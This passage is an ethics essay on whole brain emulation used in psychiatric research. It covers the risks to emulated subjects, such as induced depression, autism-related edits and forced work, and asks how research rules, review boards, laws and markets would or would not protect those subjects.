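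This worry had a technical basis. A study like Spectrum 10K compares many genomes and publishes a list of variants, each with a tiny effect on the chance of being autistic. Anyone can add up those effects to score a person, and in principle a clinic could score embryos the same way. The team thought a definitive prenatal test was unlikely because so many genes are involved. The consultation recommended that a committee control access to the data, with a majority or a veto for its autistic members. Such a committee could have refused requests for the raw data, but not controlled how people used the published list.

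Spectrum 10K closed on 30 January 2025. Autism Research Centre's *Statement from the Spectrum 10K research team* (2025) says the team no longer needed new samples because other large genetic databases had become available. Campaigners celebrated in Autistic Ltd's *Closing Spectrum 10K* (2025), though a reader warned in a comment below it that the danger remained. The reader had a point, because although protest stopped one collection of DNA, the team still plans to use existing genetic data, and the people in those databases were never promised a committee that gave autistic people a veto.

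Emulation could help attempts to make autistic people behave like everyone else. If researchers found an edit that made an emulation of Daniel less visibly autistic, somebody would try to reproduce it with a drug or brain stimulation, and schools or parents might want the treatment for children who could not refuse. Emulation would add little to prenatal screening, which depends on genes. The American company Orchid already sequences embryos to look for rare variants linked to autism.

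Some institutions already use much cruder methods. The Judge Rotenberg Center in Massachusetts has given electric shocks to autistic and other disabled residents to change their behaviour. The US Food and Drug Administration banned the device in 2020, but a court overturned the ban the next year. A gentler and more effective method might be easier to impose because it would cause less public outrage. The same method might also be what a person who wanted their autism softened had hoped for, so the misuse would be giving it to people who had not asked for it.

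### Emulations edited for work

Research on depression could be misused even if it produced only a cure. A treatment that stopped emulations from despairing could do so even when their conditions would make anybody despair. An employer who owned emulations could use the treatment to get more work out of them, even if they had good reason to want to stop.

Asperger's ward is a partial precedent. He argued for patience with difficult children, and Czech sees real sympathy in some of his writing. But Germany was short of workers and soldiers, and in a 1940 lecture Asperger defended the value of his work by citing former patients who were doing well in their jobs, the armed forces and the Nazi party. His patients may well have benefited from his help, but the regime decided what they were to become, and it killed many of those whom doctors thought could never be useful.

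Forced work by emulations would require human emulation to be reliable and cheap. Emulations would also have to outperform ordinary software, which can already do a good deal of office work. This makes forced work less likely than it seemed when emulation looked like a plausible first path to human-level AI. But if an employer wanted a particular expert's judgement, emulation would make exploitation far more efficient than any existing form of forced labour, because the employer could copy the expert, restart each copy when it got tired and remove its wish to leave.

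The short story "Lena", which the writer qntm published online in 2021, imagines a similar misuse. It is written as an encyclopaedia article about the first person to have his brain successfully copied into a computer. He lets other researchers use the copy, then loses control of it, and courts decide that he has no right to get it back. Eventually people all over the world run copies of him for routine work, and the article calmly explains how to keep them cooperative.

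The short story "Lena" is useful as a thought experiment because the misuse in it starts with a volunteer's generosity and doesn't require anyone to be especially cruel, though a story can't show that such misuse is likely. The title refers to the model Lena Forsén. Engineers used a cropped magazine photograph of her as a standard test image for decades, and kept using it after she asked for it to be retired.

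### Publishing or keeping secrets

In 2018, Aicardi, Bitsch and colleagues in the Human Brain Project's ethics group considered some of these dangers in *Opinion on 'Responsible Dual Use'*. Dual use usually means that civilian research also has military applications. The group wanted to widen the term to cover political, security, intelligence and military uses of brain research. They defined a project as being of concern if its results could threaten people's peace, health, safety or well-being, or if researchers carry it out without taking responsible account of these uses.

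The second half of this definition is more useful for psychiatry. Almost any study of despair could help somebody cause it, so the first half alone would cover most of the field. The second half concerns whether researchers have considered who might want the results and acted on that. Cameron would have failed on both counts. Hebb's case is harder to judge because Canada's defence research board funded his work.

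The opinion also recommended closer oversight of military and intelligence uses, and its publication led the project to set up a working group on dual use. But the group had noticed a conflict with the project's own commitment to open science. Research Professional News reported that open science makes misuse harder to manage, because researchers who publish everything cannot control who reads it. In a 2023 retrospective, *Ethics and Society in Brain Research*, the Human Brain Project's ethics team concluded that the line between civilian and military research was too blurred to be much help, and that regulators should concentrate on harmful uses instead.

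Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, tentatively favour openness. They are concerned more with catastrophe and political upheaval than with the treatment of individual emulations, and think the risk depends largely on computer security. Open research and free software should make emulation safer if owners can keep control of their computers, but may make it more dangerous if attackers can always break in. In that case, easily stolen computing power could also destabilise relations between countries.

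They also think emulation would be safer if it arrived sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. With less confidence, they suggest scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, so that emulations of more people would exist at the start. Both proposals would have mixed effects on the emulations themselves. Slow computers would limit how many copies a laboratory could run, and a laboratory that didn't understand the brain could hardly make someone obedient by editing them, but it would be more likely to injure them by accident.

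*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* raises a different objection to moving quickly, which is that detailed knowledge of the brain could help people build dangerous AI. This would apply equally to research on healthy brains, so it is a reason for caution about emulation in general rather than about psychiatric experiments.

Much of the disagreement about openness goes away if laboratories treat software, scans and findings separately. If a laboratory publishes the program that runs an emulation, outsiders can check it for faults, but anyone who downloads a person's scan could run a copy of that person. It is harder to decide whether to publish findings, because doctors need to read about a new way of relieving despair, and the same paper may explain how to cause it.

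### Is it too early to worry?

Many neuroscientists would probably find all this premature, given that the median estimate for a human emulation in the 2024 survey was about 2125. Saad (2025) acknowledges that discussing emulation can seem out of touch when deep learning is advancing much faster. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann complained more generally in 2007 that writers on the ethics of nanotechnology begin with "if this ever becomes possible" and a few pages later demand action as though it were already possible.

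Sceptics can add that nearly every misuse described here could be carried out more cheaply without emulations. Governments don't need them to break prisoners, and companies don't need them to predict customers' behaviour or screen embryos. Working on rules for emulated patients takes time away from living ones, including patients in hospitals that still lock people up for bad reasons. Rules written now might also fit the real technology badly.

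The sceptics seem to be right about most of the routes, at least for the next decade or two, and nobody needs a law about edited emulations this year. But their argument is weaker for scans and consent forms, because people are already making decisions about these. A few companies preserve the brains of customers who hope to be revived or emulated one day. The cubic millimetre of human cortex that scientists have mapped came from a woman having surgery for epilepsy, and anyone can download the data. A sample that small can't reveal her memories, but if a later team released data from a whole brain in the same way, nobody could recall the copies.

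The organisation responsible for a preserved brain can also change. The genetic testing company 23andMe lost data on nearly seven million customers to hackers in 2023 and went bankrupt in 2025, which put its customers' genetic data up for sale. A non-profit led by one of the company's founders bought most of the business, but it could have gone to another buyer. If an organisation storing a preserved brain has a 1% chance each year of failing or changing hands, the chance that it will do neither for 99 years, until 2125, is 0.99 to the power of 99, or about 37%.

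This argument supports modest precautions, which take little effort even if emulation never arrives. On the consent form for brain preservation, donors could state whether they accept being emulated at all, whether anyone may copy the scan, and whether researchers may ever make the emulation ill. The form could also require any new owner of the scan to accept the same terms. Somebody would still have to enforce those terms a century later, when the emulation might be unable to complain to anyone outside the laboratory.

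## What laws, review boards and public opinion would do for emulated subjects

No country has passed a law on emulated people, so the first laboratory to run one would have to work out which existing rules apply. In the United States the main one is the Common Rule, a federal regulation on research with human subjects. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Definitions for purposes of this policy* (2020) limits "human subject" to "a living individual" from whom an investigator gathers information through intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information the investigator uses.

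Most of this would fit an emulated patient fairly well. "Intervention" includes manipulating a subject's environment for research, which researchers would do if they disturbed an emulation's simulated sleep. The difficulty is the word "living", which the regulation doesn't define. A sympathetic review board could read it broadly, but most would probably conclude that software isn't alive and that they had nothing to review.

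The donor might not count as a human subject either. CITI Program's *What Protections Apply to Deceased Individuals in Research?* explains that research involving only dead people is not human-subjects research under this rule, so the rule would not cover a donor like Ruth, who is scanned after her death. If scanning stopped being fatal, a living donor's scan would be identifiable private information, and a board would normally have to review its use. That review would be about the donor's privacy, including who had access to the file, and the board would not have to ask how the person in it felt. Federal agencies have to re-examine the meaning of "identifiable" at least every four years, but they don't have to do the same for "living".

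Even a broad reading of "living" would leave large gaps in protection. The Common Rule is a condition of federal funding, according to Health Information & the Law, so a company that paid for its own research could often ignore it. The Food and Drug Administration has separate rules for trials of the products it regulates, and its definition of a human subject doesn't include the word "living". But that definition covers people who receive the product or serve as controls, and an emulation would receive only a calculation of the drug's effects. The Common Rule also excludes authorised intelligence and defence operations, which are among the more likely settings for running a copy of a person to predict that person's behaviour.

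The rule measures "minimal risk" against the discomforts of daily life. If a board took an emulation's daily life to be whatever the laboratory had been doing to it, almost any experiment would count as minimal risk. The donor's old life would be a fairer baseline.

### Helsinki, animals and the states

The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (1964), which the association last revised in 2024, would be easier to extend. It applies to "human participants" and doesn't define them as living individuals. A committee that accepted emulations as participants could reject Ruth's trial on several grounds:

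- Proven treatments for depression exist, so leaving 250 copies untreated would require a compelling scientific reason and no added risk of serious or irreversible harm.
- Research on especially vulnerable people has to respond to those people's own health needs. Ruth's copies have no need of an antidepressant until the laboratory makes them ill.
- People who can't consent may take part only if the study is likely to benefit them personally, or if its risks and burdens are minimal. A copy that became too depressed to decide would therefore have to leave the experiment, unless it was in line for a treatment that was likely to help.

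The declaration also has procedural rules that would suit emulations. When a participant depends on the researcher, someone independent must seek consent. Researchers must enter the study in a public register before they recruit anyone, and the ethics committee must have the right to suspend it. The World Medical Association's *Background information on the Declaration of Helsinki* calls the declaration a "high-level ethical principles document". It is not law, and it binds a laboratory only where a government, funder or employer adopts it.

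Animal emulations would have less protection still. The US Animal Welfare Act covers "any live or dead dog, cat, monkey" and some other warm-blooded animals. It excludes rats and mice bred for research, so it already leaves out most of the living animals used in swim tests and stress experiments. A separate policy for laboratories with federal health funding covers rodents, but only live ones.

The European Union's Directive 2010/63 is broader. It covers live vertebrates, mammal fetuses in the last third of their development, and live cephalopods such as octopuses, but not emulated mice. The directive would push scientists towards emulating mice, because it requires them to use a satisfactory method without live animals wherever possible. It does not limit what they may do to the emulated mice. Sandberg proposed judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones, but neither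 law does this.

UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It isn't binding, and it mainly covers people whose nervous systems are measured or altered, and the privacy of the resulting data. It might help a living donor stop a company from sharing a scan. It would be little use to the emulation, because whether an emulation has a nervous system of its own is disputed.

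In the United States, Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024) passed laws that deny legal personhood to artificial intelligence, animals and parts of the natural environment. It is unclear whether these laws would cover an emulation. A lawyer could argue that an emulation's intelligence is copied from a human and so isn't what legislators meant by artificial intelligence. That argument might not be enough in Utah, where the law also denies personhood to inanimate objects.

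Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would declare all AI systems nonsentient, and it defines AI to include any software capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions. Under a law like that, a judge would have to treat an emulation as feeling nothing, even if it described its despair in detail.

The law can protect a being without treating it as a person. Cruelty to a dog, for example, is a crime. But an emulation that is legally neither a person nor an animal is software that someone owns. If a thief copied Ruth's emulation, prosecutors could probably charge him only with a crime against the laboratory, not against her.

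### Balthasar and the genie

Better definitions would not be enough, because somebody has to enforce them for a subject that is unusually easy to hurt. Chomanski borrows a definition of vulnerability from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis. B is vulnerable to A if three things are true:

1. B lacks something that B needs in order to flourish.
2. B can get it only from A.
3. A is free to withhold it.

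An emulation needs computing power, a tolerable simulated body and memories that no one tampers with, all of which a laboratory controls. Chomanski treats vulnerability as a matter of degree, so an emulation is less vulnerable when it needs these things less, when the laboratory has less discretion over them, or when more independent suppliers can provide them. Chomanski adds in a footnote that suppliers who depend on one another can also help if they are antagonists, meaning that one becomes more willing to supply the need as another becomes less willing.

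Extra suppliers are a mixed blessing for emulations, however. Anyone who keeps an emulation running needs a copy of it, and anyone with a usable copy can abuse it. Suppose that each custodian has a 10% chance of abandoning the emulation and a 10% chance of mistreating it, and that the custodians act independently:

| Arrangement | Chance that nobody keeps the emulation going | Chance that somebody mistreats it |
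|---|---|---|
| One custodian | 10% | 10% |
| Three custodians, each with a full copy | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Three custodians, any two of whom must act together | 2.8% | 2.8% |

The last arrangement would encrypt the emulation with a key split three ways. This should work for a stored emulation, but a running one is harder to protect because most current systems have to decrypt a program to run it.

Chomanski uses a thought experiment to decide whether creating such a vulnerable being is acceptable. A man called Balthasar lives in a world with many frozen embryos that would otherwise never develop. A genie offers to turn one into a child with a good chance of a decent life, but the child will carry Chomanski's hidden mood-altering device, and only Balthasar will control its button.

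Balthasar has to decide whether to accept the offer, and the genie has to decide whether to make it. The genie's question, which Chomanski calls institutional, corresponds to a society deciding whether to let laboratories have this sort of power at all. Real people fall somewhere between perfectly just and sadistic. Most look after themselves first and often don't know how to help, so Chomanski thinks the offer is justified only to the extent that institutions make it in Balthasar's interest to treat the child well. The people who check on Balthasar are no better than he is, so they need incentives too.

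This seems right about abuse, but it overlooks a problem in psychiatric research. Chomanski's Balthasar presses the button because he is selfish or ignorant. The researchers in Ruth's trial might be neither. They would press it because the protocol required them to, for the sake of patients they had never met. Even perfectly just researchers would have to decide whether justice permitted the experiment, and the genie doesn't help them decide.

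### How well do review boards work?

A government could license the laboratories that create emulations, monitor them and punish abuses. Chomanski is pessimistic about all three measures. He expects licensing to attract lobbying, especially if a licence brings money or prestige. He compares monitoring and punishment to the work of child protection services, and cites studies that found no effect of mandatory reporting and investigations on children's wellbeing. He adds that an emulation's makers might lack the attachment that most parents have to their children.

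The child protection studies are hard to interpret because agencies investigate families already in trouble, so comparing their children with others can hide a real benefit of investigation. It is also unclear how far the finding applies to laboratories, which keep records and need funding in a way that families don't.

Chomanski gives little evidence that research ethics boards protect people poorly. He cites one strong critic and three papers that criticize the lack of workable criteria for judging how well the boards protect people. It is embarrassing that a system half a century old lacks such criteria, but this doesn't show that the boards do their job badly.

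The US Government Accountability Office revealed in 2009 that it had tested three commercial review boards by sending them a plan for an invented study, in which surgeons would pour about a litre of gel into women's abdomens after operations. Two boards rejected it as too risky, and the third approved it unanimously. Three boards are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the result shows why it matters who chooses the board. If each board had a one in three chance of approving a terrible study, a laboratory that was free to try three of them would get approval about 70% of the time.

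Still, two of the three boards stopped a dangerous study from its paperwork alone. The doctors who abused patients in Montreal and Guatemala did so before such review was standard, and it probably would have made some difference to what they did.

Emulations would pose problems for review boards that gel does not. Boards judge risk largely from past studies, and there would be none of emulations. Emulations could also run so fast that a board meeting once a month would miss the whole of Ruth's trial, so it would need software that monitored the copies continuously and could pause them without waiting for a vote.

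### Basl's committees and Sandberg's hardware

Chomanski's doubts are partly a reply to a philosopher who wants more oversight. Basl, in *The Ethics of Creating Artificial Consciousness*, defends a presumption against creating artificial beings with capacities like those of mammals, birds or humans:

1. Whether such a project is acceptable depends on how likely it is to create a being whose interests matter, and on how likely people are then to mistreat that being.
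2. Nobody can calculate the first probability, but researchers choose their methods because they expect them to work. People should therefore assume that success is fairly likely until they have reason to think otherwise.
3. Mistreatment is also likely, because these subjects have no oversight system and researchers may not know what is good or bad for them.
4. So the researchers need a positive justification before they begin.

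Basl compares this with injecting human stem cells into the brains of guppies for research on Parkinson's disease. If the scientists expect to produce a fish with a much more human mind, they can't keep it as they would any other guppy.

Basl thinks a laboratory could override the presumption by showing that the risk of creating such a being was very low, or by taking real care to find out what its subjects needed. He also allows an exception for research so valuable that it is worth doing however badly the subjects' lives go. Any laboratory with a promising antidepressant would be tempted to claim this exception. Basl notes that a utilitarian would grant it much more readily than a follower of Kant. The Declaration of Helsinki allows no such exception for human participants, whose rights and interests always take precedence over new knowledge.

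Basl and Schwitzgebel (2019) later proposed specialised committees to weigh the risks of new AI designs against the benefits, and expected them to permit all the AI research then under way. The members would be cognitive scientists, AI designers, philosophers and ethicists, according to Northeastern University's *Does artificial intelligence deserve the same ethical protections we give to animals?*. A committee reviewing a depression study should also include a psychiatrist and someone who has been depressed. Chomanski raises the strongest objection to the committees, which is that their members would have interests and blind spots of their own.

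Sandberg's proposal, which Chomanski quotes, would give the emulation some of the power. It would have strict privacy rights, and it would either own the hardware it ran on or have legal protection for it, because that hardware is in a sense its body. Encryption or tamper-resistant machines might make these rights harder to violate.

Chomanski answers that the people who enforced these rights would be the same sort of people whom Sandberg doesn't trust with an emulation. That is true of every right, though. Property law works tolerably well for humans even though judges and police officers are imperfect, partly because an owner can complain to several of them. A more practical objection is that an emulation that owned its hardware but had no income couldn't pay for the electricity and repairs it needed to keep running.

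It is also unclear how an emulation could own property in a state that denies it personhood. Pet trusts offer a possible model. American states let people leave money in trust for an animal, and someone else can go to court if the trustee misuses it. If legislators allowed the same for software, a laboratory could put the hardware and a maintenance fund into a trust before starting an emulation.

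### Chomanski's market in protection

Chomanski would prefer to rely on competition. He assumes that human emulations could earn money by doing useful work, and expects them to spend some of it on protection. Companies would compete to sell it to them, so each would have a reason to look for emulations that a rival was neglecting. An emulation could leave a bad protector for a better one. He also suggests letting emulations choose their citizenship, so that governments would compete to treat them well in return for taxes.

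An emulation can change protectors only if someone is obliged to hand over its file and delete the old copy. Courts would have to enforce that obligation by law, so the market would depend on the kind of institution it is meant to replace. The economist Robin Hanson expects mass copying to push emulations' wages down to little more than the cost of running them, which would leave them hardly anything to spend on protection.

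Chomanski has a separate proposal for animal emulations, which couldn't hire anybody. Outsiders could sue on behalf of an abused animal emulation and keep some of the damages. This would give people a financial reason to look for abuse, but it might also lead them to hope for it, since they would earn nothing if the animals were treated well. He suggests that companies selling liability insurance to the makers of emulations might limit this temptation. An insurer would also have good reason to inspect the laboratory first, because it would have to pay the damages.

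### A moratorium or a code of conduct

All of these remedies assume that someone will create emulations. Metzinger's proposed moratorium on research that risks artificial consciousness is meant to prevent that. Butlin and Lappas (2025), in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, reject it mainly because they think well-chosen research could reduce the risk of large-scale suffering, for example by showing how to build useful systems that aren't conscious or don't suffer. They add that a moratorium would not rule out bad outcomes, because companies may build conscious systems by accident while trying to make more capable ones. Their example is Perceiver, an AI architecture that has some elements of a global workspace although its designers were not aiming for one. Without research on artificial consciousness, people would not know what signs to look for in such systems.

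The point about accidents is much weaker for human emulations, because nobody will slice, scan and simulate an entire human brain by accident. A ban would also be easier to define for emulations than for AI in general, and easier to police as long as emulations needed enormous computers. But Butlin and Lappas's main reason against a moratorium still applies, because it would also delay research into how to keep emulations from suffering.

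The bigger weakness is that the moratorium would end in 2050, well before the median dates that neuroscientists in the 2024 survey gave for an emulated mouse or human. If those guesses are roughly right, the ban would prevent little unless governments renewed it. Every country that could afford the hardware would also have to enforce it.

Butlin and Lappas would let research continue under five voluntary principles. Organisations should:

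1. direct research on AI consciousness towards preventing mistreatment and understanding risks and benefits;
2. build conscious systems only if this contributes significantly to those aims, with effective safeguards against suffering;
3. proceed in phases and consult outside experts before each step;
4. share what they learn, but keep dangerous details from people who might misuse them;
5. avoid overconfident claims, including confident denials that a system could be conscious.

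Under the second principle, the benefits that count are mainly those that protect future artificial beings. A psychiatric trial that makes emulations depressed to help human patients would not qualify, however useful the drug. A laboratory might reply that it was also learning how emulations suffer. Butlin and Lappas accept that a project can have more than one benefit, but say the extra benefit calls for extra care because it can distract researchers from the harm.

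Butlin and Lappas wrote their principles for the present phase of AI development, up to the first reactions to a plausibly conscious system, and say that different ones will be needed once people can build such systems with confidence. A laboratory with a working human emulation could therefore say that the principles no longer applied. Nobody outside the laboratory would have to enforce them either. Butlin and Lappas suggest that investors and funders could make them a condition of support, which would help as long as the funder cared more about the emulation's treatment than about getting the drug. Lappas has a position at Conscium, a company that works on machine consciousness, so he knows the commercial pressures and is also subject to them.

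The only framework designed for emulation comes from the Carboncopies Foundation, a non-profit that wants emulation to succeed. Its *Ethics Framework* covers personal identity, moral status, fair access, and safety and oversight. The foundation calls the framework a "living document" and invites public comment. It thinks that, before the technology matures, people must answer questions such as who is responsible for an emulated mind's wellbeing. Most of neuroscience has said less on the subject. However, the foundation can't inspect or fine laboratories. Its companion site, *Ethics of Whole Brain Emulation*, has a form for registering ethical concerns, which an emulation could fill in only if it had internet access. The foundation promises that a member of its ethics team will review each concern.

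### A subject too depressed to complain

Many of the proposals rely on the emulation to do something for itself. Severe depression makes this unlikely. A copy in Ruth's trial might be unable to work, see no point in complaining and believe that it deserved no better. The proposals differ a great deal in who would act in its place:

| Remedy | Who acts for the depressed emulation | What would still be missing |
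|---|---|---|
| Basl's oversight | A committee | A way to see what happens between meetings |
| Ownership of hardware | Nobody, unless it has a trustee | Money for electricity and repairs |
| Competing protection agencies | Nobody, unless someone has paid in advance | An income |
| Lawsuits by outsiders | Anyone who finds out about the abuse | Evidence from inside the laboratory |
| Moratorium | Governments, before the emulation exists | Agreement between countries, and renewal after 2050 |
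| Butlin and Lappas's principles | The laboratory | Somebody to enforce them |
| Carboncopies framework | Anyone who submits a concern | Power over the laboratory |

An effective moratorium would protect such an emulation best, because the emulation would never be created. Among the remedies that allow the research, the lawsuits look the most promising, although Chomanski designed them for emulated cats and dogs. He distinguishes human emulations, who can shop for protection, from animal emulations, who can't. A severely depressed human emulation can't do so either while the episode lasts.

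He could reply that a healthy emulation might hire an agency before the experiment and instruct it to step in if the emulation's depression score passed an agreed limit. This would be a sensible precaution, but a new emulation would have had no chance to earn money, so the laboratory would have to pay. An agency that depended on laboratories for its fees might hesitate to act against them. Letting the emulation choose the agency, and paying the agency from a fund that all laboratories contributed to, would reduce this problem.

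Agencies and plaintiffs can act on abuse only if outsiders can see it. Lawsuits would therefore need the public register that the Declaration of Helsinki already requires for research on human participants, and an inspector who could talk to any copy and pause it. Review boards are the existing bodies closest to doing this inspection, although their record is uncertain. Oversight and lawsuits would work better together than Chomanski's contrast between centralised and competitive systems suggests, because the inspector would produce the evidence and the threat of a lawsuit would discourage the inspector from ignoring it.

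### Would voters care?

Any of this would need political support. Chomanski doubts that citizens would challenge bad rules on behalf of emulations, since most voters know little even about policies that affect them directly.

People express moral concern for emulated brains, at least in surveys. Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues at the Sentience Institute, a US think tank, ran nationally representative surveys in 2021 and 2023 with 3,500 American adults in total. They asked how much moral concern people felt for various artificial beings, including several kinds of robot and "exact digital copies of human brains". Respondents felt more concern for the brain copies than for most of the others. In 2023, 38% of respondents supported legal rights for sentient AI, and 69% favoured banning sentient AI.

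The respondents were judging something that doesn't exist, and they gave up nothing by answering. The same institute's 2017 poll found that 47% of American adults agreed with a ban on slaughterhouses, in a country where nearly everyone eats meat. Concern for emulations could prove just as shallow if research on them offered a cure for a common illness. It could also deepen once people had talked to an emulation, which would have a name, a hometown and perhaps relatives who recognised it.

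Michael Laakasuo and colleagues in Finland studied what people think of uploading itself. In four studies, including a pilot, they described a scientist who transfers his mind out of his body and asked a total of 952 participants whether this was acceptable. Familiarity with science fiction strongly predicted approval. People who cared more about purity, or who were more easily disgusted by sexual matters, were more likely to condemn it. People who were anxious about death tended to accept it more.

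Condemning uploading doesn't imply concern for the upload. Someone disgusted by the procedure might want to forbid it and, if it happened anyway, might regard the result as an abomination with no claim on anyone. Approval isn't a much more reliable sign of kindness. A later study by the same group found that people who scored higher on Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others for one's own ends, were more likely to approve of uploading.

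The surveys suggest that voters would more readily support banning human emulation before it first happens than caring for a thousand depressed copies afterwards. Even a ban might not last, because many of its supporters may be more worried about their own safety than about the emulations, and they could change their minds if emulation seemed safe and medically useful. Voters would include patients with depression and their families, who have good reason to want faster research, but not the emulations themselves. Giving every copy a vote would let whoever owned the most computers decide elections.
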